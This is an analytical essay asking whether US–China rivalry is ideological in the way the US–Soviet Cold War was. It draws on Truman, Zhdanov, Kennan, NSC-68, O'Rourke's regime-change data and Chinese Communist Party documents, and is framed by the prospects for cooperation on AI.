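# Whether US–China rivalry is ideological in the way the US–Soviet Cold War was, and what that means for cooperation on AI

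## What made the US–Soviet Cold War an ideological conflict?

The Cold War was a contest for power and influence between the United States and the Soviet Union from about 1947 to 1991. They never openly fought each other, but each armed and financed governments, parties and guerrilla armies on several continents and built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. Officials and scholars have argued for some years about whether the United States and China, today's two strongest states and the two leaders in artificial intelligence (AI), are in a second Cold War.

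That debate bears on AI because American and Soviet leaders made agreements to lower the risk of nuclear war while remaining enemies, and many people conclude that American and Chinese leaders could do the same for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Whether they are right depends partly on how similar the two rivalries are, especially in ideology, which most people remember as central to the first. If the US–China rivalry is less ideological, cooperation might be easier now than it was then. That inference is weaker, though, if ideology was never the main obstacle, or if something else led Washington and Moscow to cooperate and has no counterpart today. Much therefore depends on how ideological the first Cold War was, and historians still disagree about that.

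### The two rivalries in outline

Americans and Soviets fought Nazi Germany as allies but fell out over the peace. Between 1945 and 1948, Communist parties with Soviet backing took control of most of Eastern Europe. In March 1947 President Harry Truman promised American help to governments under Communist pressure, and that September the Soviet Union brought Europe's main Communist parties into a new organisation, the Cominform. In 1949 twelve Western states founded NATO, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and Communists won the civil war in China. The Korean War lasted from 1950 to 1953. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two sides closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Relations eased from the late 1960s, a period historians call détente, and worsened again after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader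 in 1985, the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991.

The American rivalry with China has been less steady. Within two years of the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, Chinese and American soldiers were fighting each other in Korea. President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, the two governments opened full diplomatic relations in 1979, and trade and contact grew for about three decades. Xi Jinping became leader of the Chinese Communist Party in 2012. The next year he issued Document 9, a communiqué that banned seven "false" ideas from public discussion, including constitutional democracy and the existence of universal values (Daly, 2022, *China and the United States*). The first Trump administration named China as the main strategic challenge to the United States in 2017, and a tariff war began in 2018. In 2019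 Henry Kissinger, who had arranged Nixon's trip, warned that the two countries were in "the foothills of a Cold War". In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

Daly thinks the US–China rivalry is a second Cold War and dates it from 2012. Michael Auslin of Stanford's Hoover Institution disagrees, in the roundtable that opens with Rehman's *Are the United States and China in a New Cold War?*. He argues that the first Cold War was a struggle between two opposed systems that each sought to defeat the other, and that neither Washington nor Beijing has such an aim today. Both his account of the first Cold War and his claim about the present need to be checked against the evidence.

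### What counts as an ideological rivalry

In foreign policy, an ideology is a shared and fairly systematic set of beliefs about how societies work and the right way to govern them. Marxism-Leninism, the Soviet doctrine, was an ideology. Liberal democracy is also one, though few Americans would call it that. A rivalry is ideological when each side's doctrine shapes what it wants and what it fears from the other. Every great power has some such beliefs, so their existence alone is little evidence that a rivalry is ideological.

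Doctrine can enter a conflict as a cause, a justification or a lens. It is a cause when leaders do something because their doctrine calls for it and would not have done it otherwise, such as backing a revolution in a distant country with no bases or oil. It is a justification when leaders act for ordinary reasons of security or power and cite doctrine to win consent. It is a lens when leaders use it to decide who is dangerous. For example, Washington did not rearm in response to Britain's first atomic test in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union's.

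There is good evidence that American leaders used ideology to justify their policies. Truman's 1947 speech followed advice, reportedly from Senator Arthur Vandenberg, to play on the public's fear, according to Milestone Documents' *Truman Doctrine*. Three years later, a secret paper called NSC-68 argued for a large military build-up. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, said its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*. Neither account shows that Truman or Acheson disbelieved the message, since people often exaggerate things they believe. This is one reason motives are poor evidence in the dispute.

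Doctrine and conduct are easier to observe, and three tests of them can be put to any great power:

1. Does it hold a universalist ideology, meaning a doctrine that claims to be right for every country and not only for the one that holds it?
2. Does it practise regime promotion, meaning deliberate efforts by force, money, training or covert action to make other states adopt or keep a type of government?
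3. Does it fear that the other side's ideas will undermine it at home?

A state can pass one test and fail another. For example, a government might fear foreign ideas but have no wish to export its own. Its ideology would then be defensive, a way to protect its legitimacy at home and keep the world tolerant of it. Even passing all three tests does not establish a government's motive, since it may install friendly regimes abroad purely to feel safer. The tests can show whether two rivalries share the features people have in mind when they call the Cold War ideological.

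### Two doctrines for the whole world

There is little doubt that both sides meet the first test, and their plainest statements date from the same year. In *Special Message to the Congress on Greece and Turkey*, Truman (1947) asked for $400 million to support two governments that Britain could no longer afford to help. The Greek government faced a Communist-led insurgency, and Turkey wanted money to modernise. Truman justified the request with a much broader claim, that nearly every nation had to choose between "alternative ways of life". He described one as based on the will of the majority, free elections and personal liberty, and the other as minority rule through terror, a controlled press and fixed elections. He said American policy must be to support free peoples against armed minorities and outside pressure, and he set no geographical limit.

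The same speech also makes a strategic argument, separate from the one about ways of life. Truman told Congress to glance at a map and warned that if Greece fell, the effect on Turkey would be immediate and disorder might spread through the Middle East. His case for Turkey rested almost entirely on this reasoning. He called Greece democratic while acknowledging its government's faults, but said of Turkey only that its integrity was essential to order in the region. Truman himself thus presented both the universal doctrine and the strategic case that critics would later say was the real one.

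Andrei Zhdanov, Stalin's chief ideologist, gave the Soviet counterpart that September at the founding meeting of the Cominform. His speech, *Zhdanov on the International Situation* (Zhdanov, 1947), divided the world into an imperialist camp under the United States and an anti-imperialist one based on the Soviet Union and the new Communist-led states of Eastern Europe. He placed almost everyone, describing India, Egypt and Syria as sympathetic to the anti-imperialist camp and assigning even the socialist parties then governing Britain and France to the imperialist one, as American satellites.

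Zhdanov's view of the world drew on an older theory. George Kennan, an American diplomat who had served in Moscow, summarised it in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947), an article he published that July under the name "X". According to Kennan, Communist thought in 1916 held that the system of production determines the character of public life, that capitalism exploits workers and cannot distribute goods fairly, that it must end in a revolutionary transfer of power, and that imperialism, capitalism's last phase, leads to war. Lenin had applied this theory to foreign policy. He argued that socialism might win first in one country, which would then rise against the remaining capitalist world and draw the oppressed classes of other countries to its side.

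American universalism was less straightforward. *NSC 68*, a 1950 National Security Council paper that Paul Nitze of the State Department led the drafting of, said that a free society welcomes diversity and feels no compulsion to make other societies conform. A few paragraphs later, it set the goal of "a fundamental change in the nature of the Soviet system" and looked forward to a world society founded on consent. These statements are hard to reconcile unless *NSC 68* meant that free societies can tolerate any system, provided its people have chosen it. That rule condemned the Soviet system as such, and it applied to every country.

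Both sides made universal claims, but these did not commit either side to fight by a set date. Kennan argued that Soviet leaders saw no need to hurry the fall of capitalism, because they thought it inevitable, and could retreat before superior force without shame. He thought this made them easier to deal with than Napoleon or Hitler in one respect but harder in another, since a single defeat would not discourage them. Zhdanov told the assembled parties that capitalism and socialism would coexist for a long period and that cooperation was possible if both sides kept their obligations. This may have been stock phrasing, but he had no foreign audience to win over. Nitze listed coexistence "on tolerable terms" among the immediate aims of American policy. Kennan also warned that a Soviet signature on a document implying common aims was a tactical manoeuvre and that Americans should read it as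 one.

### How each side tried to choose other countries' governments

The Soviet Union began promoting its own form of government in countries where its army was present in 1945. Zhdanov described the results as popular revolutions, in which workers and peasants took power, broke up the estates and nationalised industry. Truman said that totalitarian regimes had been forced on several peoples, and named Poland, Romania and Bulgaria. Each country became a one-party state on the Soviet model, and Moscow later used its army to keep such states in place, in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

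Where its army could not reach, Moscow worked through Communist parties. According to the text reproduced in *The Founding of the Cominform* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History), the Cominform's formal task was to exchange experience and, where necessary, coordinate the parties' activity by mutual agreement. CVCE (2011), a research centre on European history, says that in practice it was an instrument for keeping close control over Western parties in particular. Zhdanov's instructions fit that description. He told the French and Italian Communists, both mass parties, to lead the resistance to American aid for Europe and to denounce anyone at home who collaborated with it. He did not tell them to seize power. Kennan had predicted as much, writing that Moscow regarded premature revolutions abroad as close to treason if they might embarrass the Soviet state.

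In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke used declassified files to compile the fullest count of American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. She found 64 covert and 6 overt attempts between 1947 and 1989. Twenty-five of the covert attempts ended with American-backed forces in power. She sorted the attempts by the kind of security interest that she believes motivated them.

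| Type of operation in O'Rourke's data | Aim | Covert | Overt | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Overthrow a military rival or split its alliance | 23 | 2 | Albania, Ukraine, Afghanistan |
| Preventive | Stop a state from drifting into the Soviet alliance | 25 | 1 | Iran, Italy, Indonesia |
| Hegemonic | Keep a neighbouring state subordinate | 18 | 3 | Guatemala, Chile, Grenada |

The covert column adds up to 66, not 64, probably because O'Rourke's list includes two operations, in Syria and Grenada, that Washington called off before they started. The German broadcaster DW counts 72 attempts for the same years, which matches the longer list.

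Such a count depends on its coding rules. O'Rourke defines a regime change as an operation to replace another state's effective leadership by significantly altering its ruling elite, administration or institutions, and she calls it covert if the intervening government does not publicly acknowledge its role. She required at least three primary documents for each case. She counted campaigns by target, so eight years of plots, raids and sabotage against Fidel Castro's Cuba count as one case, as do three coup attempts in Guatemala in 1954. She excluded secret aid to governments already in power, such as American help to the Saudi royal family, but included American help to ruling parties in competitive elections in Italy, France, Japan and Chile.

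These rules fit the second test imperfectly. O'Rourke excludes most efforts to keep a type of government in place, although these are a form of regime promotion. She also counts efforts to replace one general with another, which are not. The data are therefore a sound measure of how often Washington tried to decide who ruled abroad, but a much rougher measure of how often it tried to spread a system of government.

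Dov Levin, also a political scientist, counted the times between 1946 and 2000 that a great power deliberately acted, openly or secretly, to help or hurt one side in another country's election. He found 81 interventions by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or its successor, Russia. O'Rourke has only 16 election cases, mainly because Levin counts each election separately and she groups repeated efforts in one country. John Owen's data cover only the open use of force, but over a longer period. By O'Rourke's account, he found 209 cases between 1510 and 2010. Owen argues that these cluster in eras when rival creeds divide elites across many countries at once. Catholicism and Protestantism once did this, and communism, fascism and liberalism did so in the twentieth century, so on his view the Cold War belongs to a recurring kind of conflict.

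The American figures establish that regime promotion was routine US policy under presidents of both parties. O'Rourke studied the United States because declassification rules, congressional inquiries and reporters have exposed its secrets. No comparable record exists for the Soviet side, so the figures don't prove that Washington meddled more than Moscow.

### Fear of the other side's ideas at home

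Soviet fear of Western ideas was part of how the state worked. As Kennan reconstructed it, Stalin had justified the secret police in 1924 by pointing to the capitalist states encircling the country. Once the party declared that it had abolished capitalism within Soviet borders, it could no longer admit that discontent might arise there on its own, so it had to treat every opponent as an agent of reactionary forces abroad. Kennan called this picture of the outside world a "semi-myth" that the regime needed to explain the dictatorship. Officials whose careers depended on the belief that the country was under siege had to keep believing it, and the hostility that the regime imagined helped produce real hostility.

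Nitze explained the same fear in loftier terms. He wrote for the National Security Council that freedom was "peculiarly and intolerably subversive" of a system built on submission, and that its mere survival elsewhere threatened the Kremlin. The language is overheated, and Nitze meant it to alarm officials, but Soviet conduct supports his main claim. Moscow jammed American radio broadcasts from 1948, barred most of its citizens from travelling to the West, and backed East Germany's decision to build the Berlin Wall in 1961.

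Nitze also asserted that Soviet ideas posed no such danger to a free society. American behaviour in those years is hard to reconcile with this claim. Nine days after the speech on Greece and Turkey, Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees, and by 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy was building a career on hunting Communists in government. Nitze wrote in the same section that no other system was as capable as the Soviet one of exploiting the divisive trends in American society. The worry was more concrete in France and Italy, where voters might put Communists in office, and American money went to the Communists' opponents from 1947.

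Both governments thus pass the third test, though not equally. The Soviet state could not survive open competition with Western ideas and organised itself accordingly. Communist ideas posed no such threat to the American state, whose alarm about them rose and fell. Kennan thought that Soviet ideology drew much of its strength from a belief in capitalist decay, so the United States could damage it more by visibly coping with its own problems than by making threats. He added that American disunity gave Communists everywhere hope.

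### Did ideology drive what they did?

The founding texts treat ideology as one cause of the conflict but not the only one. Kennan's first sentence traces Soviet power to "ideology and circumstances", and he thought few tasks were harder than judging how much each mattered. In his paper's opening historical survey, Nitze told the National Security Council that the crisis arose because the war had left only two great centres of power and because one of them held "a new fanatic faith". Scholars have tried to separate these causes ever since.

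Some historians hold that ideology drove conduct. Odd Arne Westad, in a line Rehman quotes, describes a system of "total victory or total defeat" in which neither side could picture a lasting compromise. He traces American and Soviet interventions in Asia, Africa and Latin America to rival ideas of how poor countries should become modern, since many of these places had little military value to either power. Nigel Gould-Davies, a British scholar and former diplomat, argues that sceptics assume an ideological state must be rash and rigid, and then treat every sign of caution as evidence that ideology did not matter. Kennan's portrait of patient believers shows how that assumption can be wrong. Mark Kramer, who has worked extensively in the archives opened after the Soviet collapse, also finds that Marxist-Leninist belief had a real influence on Moscow's decisions.

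Realists, who explain what states do by the distribution of power and the search for security, respond with cases in which ideology and power conflicted and states put power first. The most familiar is American support for dictators. In 1953, for example, the CIA helped to overthrow Iran's democratically elected leader and gave the Shah near-absolute power (Fortune, 2026). O'Rourke finds that Washington backed authoritarian forces in 44 of its 64 covert operations, and that at least six of those 44 aimed to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian regime. In about one in eight covert operations, it pushed an authoritarian state towards democracy. She concludes that American leaders pragmatically supported whoever would serve American security.

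Teaching American History names the columnist Walter Lippmann and the former vice-president Henry Wallace among the early opponents of Truman's policy. In 1947, Lippmann warned that resisting communism everywhere would tie the United States to many weak client governments and make it answerable for them.

O'Rourke's figures rule out the idea that Washington was mainly exporting democracy, but reviewers questioned whether they also rule out ideology. Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Roundtable 13-3* that if only power counts, a new government in the same position would face the same pressures as the old one and behave in the same way, so a state that cared only about security would have little reason to replace the old one. O'Rourke replies that leaders plainly do believe it matters who rules, which concedes much of the point. Ryan Grauer, one of the reviewers, also finds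 it hard to see rational calculation in the record, since the first eighteen offensive operations all failed and nearly all of them used the same method, support for armed dissidents. He suggests that sheer hostility to communism may have kept the policy going, though he does not claim to have shown it.

O'Rourke explains Washington's support for dictators by arguing that it promoted democracy when it thought most people in a country shared its interests, and a narrower regime when it thought only a minority did. She notes that democratisation took a larger place in American policy after communism lost its popular appeal. This suggests that Washington often chose dictators over democracy in response to that appeal. American regime promotion in these decades was far more consistently anti-communist than democratic, but anti-communism is still a preference about types of government.

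Quarrels among Communist states are harder to reconcile with the view that the Cold War was ideological. Stalin's bloc expelled Yugoslavia from the Cominform in 1948. The United States tried to bring down Communist rule in Albania but left neighbouring Communist Yugoslavia alone. China and the Soviet Union, allies from 1950, were denouncing each other by the early 1960s and exchanged fire on their border in 1969. Sharing a doctrine evidently did not give these states the same interests, but much of what they fought about was doctrine. Mao Zedong accused Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, of betraying the revolution by seeking coexistence with the Americans, and each party claimed to be the true interpreter of Lenin. Kennan had noticed that a movement whose leadership must always be right has no room for a second source of truth. The claim to a single truth that unites followers of a universalist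 ideology can therefore also divide them when more than one party makes it.

Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972 is the realists' strongest evidence, because it is hard to explain if ideology was the main cause of the Cold War. China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution and was by most measures further from American values than the Soviet Union was. O'Rourke lists American operations against the Chinese government from 1949 until 1968, only four years before the visit. Nixon and Mao met because both feared the Soviet Union more than they feared each other.

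On balance, the evidence suggests that ideology mattered mainly by shaping how each side interpreted events. It led Americans to see a Communist victory in a small, poor country as a gain for Moscow, and Soviet leaders to see a Western loan as the first step to subjection. In some cases ideology also drove policy directly, most visibly when Moscow remade Eastern Europe on the Soviet pattern, although a ring of friendly but non-Communist governments might have met its need for security. Finland, which kept its own political system in return for deferring to Moscow on foreign policy, suggests that such an arrangement was possible. When ideology conflicted with the need to respond to a pressing danger, as it did for Nixon and Mao, leaders put the danger first.

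### How the intensity changed

Comparisons with "the Cold War" usually refer to its opening years, which were not typical. Even then, the conflict was as intense as it was partly by chance. The policy paper NSC-68 unnerved the president who had asked for it and seemed likely to be forgotten, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the paper became the basis of American strategy, though few people had read it before then.

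The operations that O'Rourke classes as offensive, those aimed at the Soviet Union and its established allies, roughly show how the rivalry changed. The United States began fifteen of them in 1949 and 1950, and thirteen had failed by 1956. It started three more between 1958 and 1961, against Communist rule in Tibet, North Vietnam and Cuba, and then none for eighteen years. Between 1979 and 1982 it started another five, which included arming rebels in Afghanistan and Nicaragua and supporting the opposition in Poland. O'Rourke thinks that Washington had learned how hard it was to dislodge an entrenched Soviet ally, and tried again when the Soviet system began to weaken, so the long gap does not prove that Americans had stopped objecting to communism.

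Moscow's doctrine shifted too after Stalin died in 1953. In 1956 Khrushchev told his party that war with the capitalist states was no longer inevitable, and Moscow dissolved the Cominform the same year. He expected socialism to win by outproducing capitalism. That was still a universalist claim, but it allowed for a long peace. The Soviet invasion of Hungary a few months later showed that Moscow did not extend this patience to states already inside its bloc.

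Détente brought the first treaties limiting the two nuclear arsenals, and both governments spoke of normal relations, but neither stopped promoting regimes elsewhere. During détente, the United States worked to bring down an elected Marxist president in Chile and backed one side in Angola's civil war while Moscow and Cuba backed another. The superpowers had in effect agreed to stop contesting each other's core territory while continuing to compete in the rest of the world.

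The last swing in ideological hostility, in the 1980s, was the sharpest. President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and openly supported anti-Communist rebels. By 1988 he was walking through Red Square with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and telling reporters that the phrase belonged to another era. That December Gorbachev told the United Nations that relations between states should be freed of ideology and that every nation had the right to choose its own system. When Poles, Hungarians, East Germans and Czechoslovaks exercised that right the following year, he did not use Soviet troops to stop them. The Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the United States, and would exist for two more years.

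## Does China try to spread its political system?

Chinese leaders studied the Soviet collapse closely, and Xi Jinping blames it partly on ideology. In January 2013, seven weeks after becoming general secretary, he told the Party's new Central Committee that one important reason for the collapse was that Soviet Communists had repudiated Lenin, Stalin and their whole history. He said Party branches then stopped functioning, the army stopped following the Party, and the state fell apart. In the same speech, published in official English as *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (2024), he predicted that socialism would outlast capitalism everywhere. To judge whether China tries to spread its system, we need to compare these views with what Beijing does abroad.

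### The Party's fear of Western ideas

China passes the test of fearing foreign ideas at home about as clearly as the Soviet Union did. The best evidence is Document 9, the communiqué that the Central Committee's General Office sent to officials in April 2013. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained the text, and ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) is a full translation. The drafters named seven dangerous currents of opinion:

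- Western constitutional democracy
- "universal values"
- civil society
- neoliberal economics
- the Western idea of a free press
- "historical nihilism", meaning attacks on the Party's record
- doubts about whether China's reforms are really socialist

The drafters explained how each one threatened the Party's hold on power. They said advocates of civil society, for example, wanted to "squeeze the Party out" of local leadership. They accused Western embassies, media and charities of cultivating "anti-government forces" inside China, and warned of "colour revolutions", the popular uprisings that had toppled governments in Georgia and Ukraine. They told officials to give no outlet to views they considered incorrect. The last item on the list covers both critics who think the reforms have gone too far towards capitalism and those who think they haven't gone far enough, which suggests the Party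 was guarding its monopoly on interpretation as much as keeping out Western influence.

In 2013, ChinaFile's editors could not tell whether the drafters of Document 9 spoke for one faction or for the whole leadership, although the covering note claimed the leadership's approval. Yang Tianshi, a senior scholar who advised the State Council, objected in an online essay that the drafters had wrongly attributed people's legitimate calls for reform to hostile forces, as Boehler reported in *Party's attempt to crack whip comes under fire*. Later events resolved much of this doubt. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023) treats the communiqué as an early statement of the main themes of Xi's rule, including Party control of all media and of how history is told.

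The fear is also older than Xi. *China's Threat to Global Democracy* (2022), by the American political scientist Michael Beckley and the historian Hal Brands, collects similar statements from his three predecessors. Deng Xiaoping spoke of a "smokeless World War III" against the Party. Jiang Zemin warned colleagues in 1998 that American engagement and containment were both meant to change China's socialist system. Hu Jintao told his diplomats much the same in 2003. Trade was growing and relations were fairly good in these years, so friendlier American policy evidently did little to remove the suspicion. Beckley and Brands think Chinese leaders are wrong to believe that Washington is actively trying to overthrow them, but right that a world run on liberal principles makes their position insecure.

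### A law of history, but no model to copy

It is harder to say whether the Party's doctrine is universalist, because Xi has made statements on both sides, sometimes in one speech. In January 2013 he told the Central Committee that Marx and Engels had been right, that "capitalism is doomed to failure and socialism will prevail", and that the trend was irreversible. That claim applies to every country, but he attached no date to it. He said Western countries would keep their economic, technological and military lead for a long time, and that the two systems would have to cooperate as well as compete. Like the Soviet leaders Kennan described in 1947, Xi saw no need to hurry. He quoted Deng's estimate that consolidating socialism might take dozens of generations, and noted that only seventy-odd generations separate modern China from Confucius.

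He also said that no path of development suits every country. He said many poor countries had adopted the Western model under pressure after the Cold War and had suffered conflict and disorder as a result. He retold an ancient story about a young man who went to another state to learn its people's elegant way of walking, failed, forgot his own, and had to crawl home. The two claims are compatible if history has one destination and each nation finds its own way there. Stalin's Soviet Union allowed countries such as Yugoslavia much less room to choose their own route.

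The speech should be read with care. Xi gave it behind closed doors, and the Party's theoretical journal printed a long version only in 2019. Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019), which introduces and translates that version, cautions that nobody outside knows what editors changed before publication. The translations also differ on a key sentence. In the official English, building a better socialism will help China "win the competitive edge", while in Palladium's it will help China win "the dominant position". Xi also complained that some of the officials he was addressing thought communism illusory, and a leader who wants to restore discipline has reason to sound more certain of victory than he is.

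In October 2017, Xi said in his *Report at 2017 19th Party Congress* that Chinese socialism was "blazing a new trail for other developing countries to achieve modernization" and offered "a new option" to nations that wanted to develop quickly and keep their independence. These phrases carry weight because the general secretary's report to the congress, which meets every five years, is the most authoritative statement of the Party's aims, as CSIS's *How Xi Jinping's "New Era" Should Have Ended U.S. Debate* points out. Many Americans took the passage as an announcement that China would export its system.

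Six weeks later Xi told a Beijing meeting of nearly 300 political parties that China would neither import foreign models nor export its own, and would not ask others to copy its practice, according to Belt and Road Portal's *Xi calls on world political parties to build community with shared future* (2017). But he still offered China as an example, promising in the same speech that the Party would study how human societies develop and let other countries have its findings. Zheng Yongnian, then director of the East Asian Institute in Singapore, noticed that Xi had in effect acknowledged that a Chinese model exists, according to CCAS's *China-United Front*. For decades Chinese officials had preferred to call their country's path unique.

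The Global Civilization Initiative, which Xi launched in March 2023, contains the same tension. He urged countries to "refrain from imposing their own values or models on others", but in the same address he offered to share with foreign parties the Party's experience of governing, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Xi Jinping Attends the CPC in Dialogue with World Political Parties* (2023). Xi listed democracy and freedom among humanity's "common values", although the Party had condemned "universal values" ten years earlier. The difference is that he left each civilisation to decide what the words mean. On that reading, a one-party state can call itself democratic and outsiders have no standing to object.

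The Party makes one universal claim about where history is going and another that no country should have to answer to foreigners for its political system. It does not claim that every country should now have a Leninist party, which is the biggest difference between its doctrine and the one Zhdanov set out. But its rejection of liberal universalism applies to the whole world, and any government under pressure to hold elections or release prisoners can use it.

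### How far does the insecurity reach?

Scholars disagree about Beijing's aims, but they mostly agree that the Party wants above all to stay in power. Foot (2021), a British specialist on China's foreign relations, describes a debate over whether Beijing's intentions are mainly defensive and it wants only a "world safe for autocracy", or whether it wants to shrink the space that liberal democracies need to thrive.

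The American political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss made the best-known case for the defensive reading in *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019), arguing that China had not tried to export revolution or topple democracy since Mao's day. Xi's slogan of the "Chinese dream" is about wealth and power for the Chinese nation, so it has little appeal to people in other countries. China's economic success is also hard to copy, because it depended on a huge internal market, abundant labour and an authoritarian government committed to abandoning central planning. In another article, Weiss wrote that China, unlike the Soviet Union, "has no coherent ideology with international appeal". But she also thinks Chinese policy does harm. It has made life easier for other authoritarian governments, and the Party's efforts to silence critics abroad have damaged free speech, especially among people of Chinese descent.

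Beckley and Brands quote her essay as an example of what they think analysts get wrong. They use nearly the same phrase, "safe for autocracy", but argue that a government so insecure cannot limit its efforts to its own country. Uprisings spread from one autocracy to another, as in Eastern Europe in 1989 and the Arab world in 2011. Chinese citizens can also compare their government with successful democracies. Xi therefore has reason to help autocrats survive and to want democracies to look chaotic. They call this "democracy prevention", a term from the political scientist Jason Brownlee. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, likewise includes the advance of autocratic norms in what he sees as China's long-standing strategy to displace American leadership.

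Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, focuses instead on how much belief matters inside the Party. In Asia Society's *The World According to Xi Jinping*, he writes that under Xi ideology drives policy more often than it justifies decisions made for other reasons. He supports this in Foreign Affairs, where the essay also ran, partly by arguing that Xi's theoretical writings are far more extensive than those of any Chinese leader since Mao. Rudd sees Xi moving politics towards Lenin, economics towards Marx and foreign policy towards nationalism. The first two moves are good evidence that Xi means what he says about socialism. The third fits poorly with a campaign to convert other countries, since nationalism is the part of a doctrine that foreigners are least able to adopt. According to Inside Story's review of his later book, Rudd also thinks Xi's thought offers the world an alternative,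 authoritarian model of development, but offering an alternative is compatible with everything Weiss says.

Nathan Levine, an adviser at the Asia Society, thinks ideological competition will happen whatever Beijing intends. He argues in *Ideological Competition With China Is Inevitable* that advocating human rights and liberal government is itself ideological and directly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party's worldview. Americans of both parties intend to keep advocating them. If Levine is right, even a purely defensive Chinese doctrine would produce an ideological conflict, because the two sides disagree about whether outsiders may criticise how a government treats its own people.

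Two Cold War scholars find the Soviet comparison misleading. Westad, who puts ideology at the centre of the first Cold War, sees much more nationalism than internationalism in today's China. Thomas Christensen, a political scientist and former State Department official, argued in *There Will Not Be a New Cold War* (2021) that Washington and Beijing are not fighting a global ideological struggle for the allegiance of third countries. Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, agrees in *Is the Cold War coming back?*. He accepts that Beijing craves outside approval of its system because this helps legitimise the Party at home, but he thinks its efforts fall short of the threats and inducements Moscow used to pull countries into a Marxist-Leninist orbit.

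Two of China's leading international relations scholars gave their views in a 2021 issue of the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, titled *Can China Keep Rising?* Wang Jisi of Peking University described an old tacit bargain in which the United States would not openly try to destabilise China's internal order and China would not deliberately weaken the American-led international order. He thought both halves were breaking down. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University expected Beijing to contest the idea that Western political values are valid everywhere, to create an ideological climate that favours China's rise. This is more assertive than Wang's almost purely defensive account, but Yan does not predict that Beijing will claim universal validity for its own values. Both men write within limits that the Party sets, so their agreement with the official line that China does not export its model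 proves little by itself.

The motives of China's leaders are as hard to establish as Truman's or Stalin's were, but Weiss and her critics expect different behaviour from China. If Weiss is right, China should work with any government that respects its interests, whatever its political system. If Beckley and Brands are right, China should favour autocracies and try to weaken democracies even where it has little else to gain.

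### What Beijing does for other governments

Under Mao, China tried to spread communism abroad, as the Soviet Union did. It armed and trained Communist insurgents in Southeast Asia and gave the Malayan Communists a radio station in China, which Deng's government closed in 1981. China does nothing comparable now. No foreign party takes instructions from Beijing as the Cominform's members did from Moscow, and China does not invade other countries to install Communist governments or sponsor revolutionary armies to create them.

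The Chinese Communist Party cultivates parties of many kinds, whereas the Soviet-led Cominform's nine members were all Communist. By 2017 the Chinese party was in regular contact with more than 400 parties and organisations in about 160 countries, according to the Belt and Road Portal, and Xi said he would like to invite 15,000 foreign party members to China over the following five years. The leaders who addressed the 2023 meeting included the presidents of Nicaragua and Venezuela, both authoritarian, and the leaders of South Africa, Mongolia, Timor-Leste and Grenada, which hold competitive elections.

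China uses some of this contact to teach foreigners how to govern. In a 2024 study for the Atlantic Council, Niva Yau examined Chinese government files describing 795 training programmes for foreign officials in 2021 and 2022. She found that organisers regularly worked lessons in favour of Chinese governance into courses on other subjects. The teaching is more direct at the Mwalimu Julius Nyerere Leadership School in Tanzania, which opened in 2022. The Chinese Communist Party paid about $40 million towards the school, which serves the former liberation movements that came to power in Tanzania, South Africa, Mozambique, Angola, Namibia and Zimbabwe. The American news site Axios reported in 2023 that Chinese instructors there taught that a ruling party should stand above the government and the courts.

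That lesson is central to the Leninist system, and teaching it to foreign ruling parties is regime promotion by any reasonable definition. This doesn't establish that the promotion is large or effective. All six parties had governed for decades before the school existed, some with habits learned from Moscow. One of them, South Africa's African National Congress, lost its majority in the 2024 election and formed a coalition with its rivals.

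Surveillance exports worry Western governments more. By 2020, Chinese companies had sold or were operating surveillance systems in more than eighty countries, according to Beckley and Brands, who expect cheap monitoring to make existing autocracies harsher and push weak democracies towards autocracy. Weiss names Iran, Venezuela and Zimbabwe among the buyers, but also Kenya and Ecuador. Venezuelan officials visited Shenzhen in 2008, learned that a national identity card could let them track citizens' behaviour, and had the Chinese company ZTE help build one. Ecuador's government installed Chinese cameras from 2011, but residents complained that there were too few police to watch the footage, and the administration that took office in 2017 opened an investigation into alleged abuses. The equipment makes repression easier for a government already inclined to it. It may also help the companies'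 customers stay in power longer, but companies that sell to anyone who pays are not choosing who rules.

Beijing also helps autocrats directly. It has used its veto at the United Nations (UN) Security Council, often alongside Russia, to shield authoritarian governments, and it lends to rulers who could not meet Western conditions on corruption or human rights. Hass says Chinese money let leaders in countries such as Venezuela and Zimbabwe go on governing badly. Beckley and Brands say China also provides riot-control gear and advice on surveillance, and helps governments in and near Central Asia hunt down exiles.

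Beijing has also let some autocrats down. Weiss recalls that it voted for sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Before the 2008 Olympics it pressed Sudan, which bought its weapons, to accept peacekeepers in Darfur. In 2011 it voted to refer Libya's Muammar Gaddafi to the International Criminal Court, then chose not to block the resolution authorising the air campaign that brought him down. It regretted the result, and in Syria's civil war it vetoed resolutions that it thought threatened forcible regime change. At a Stanford seminar summarised in APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, Weiss argued that Beijing has more recently held back in supporting Russia's war in Ukraine because it fears Western sanctions more than it values solidarity with another autocracy.

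Southeast Asia offers a rough test of the two predictions, since its governments range from Communist to democratic and all deal heavily with Beijing. Weiss and Thomas Pepinsky, a specialist on the region, explained on The China Project's *Avoiding ideological conflict with Beijing* that they found ideological affinity does not predict which of these governments are close to China. Vietnam is the clearest example. Its Communist party governs much as China's does, but the two countries fought a war in 1979 and still contest islands in the South China Sea.

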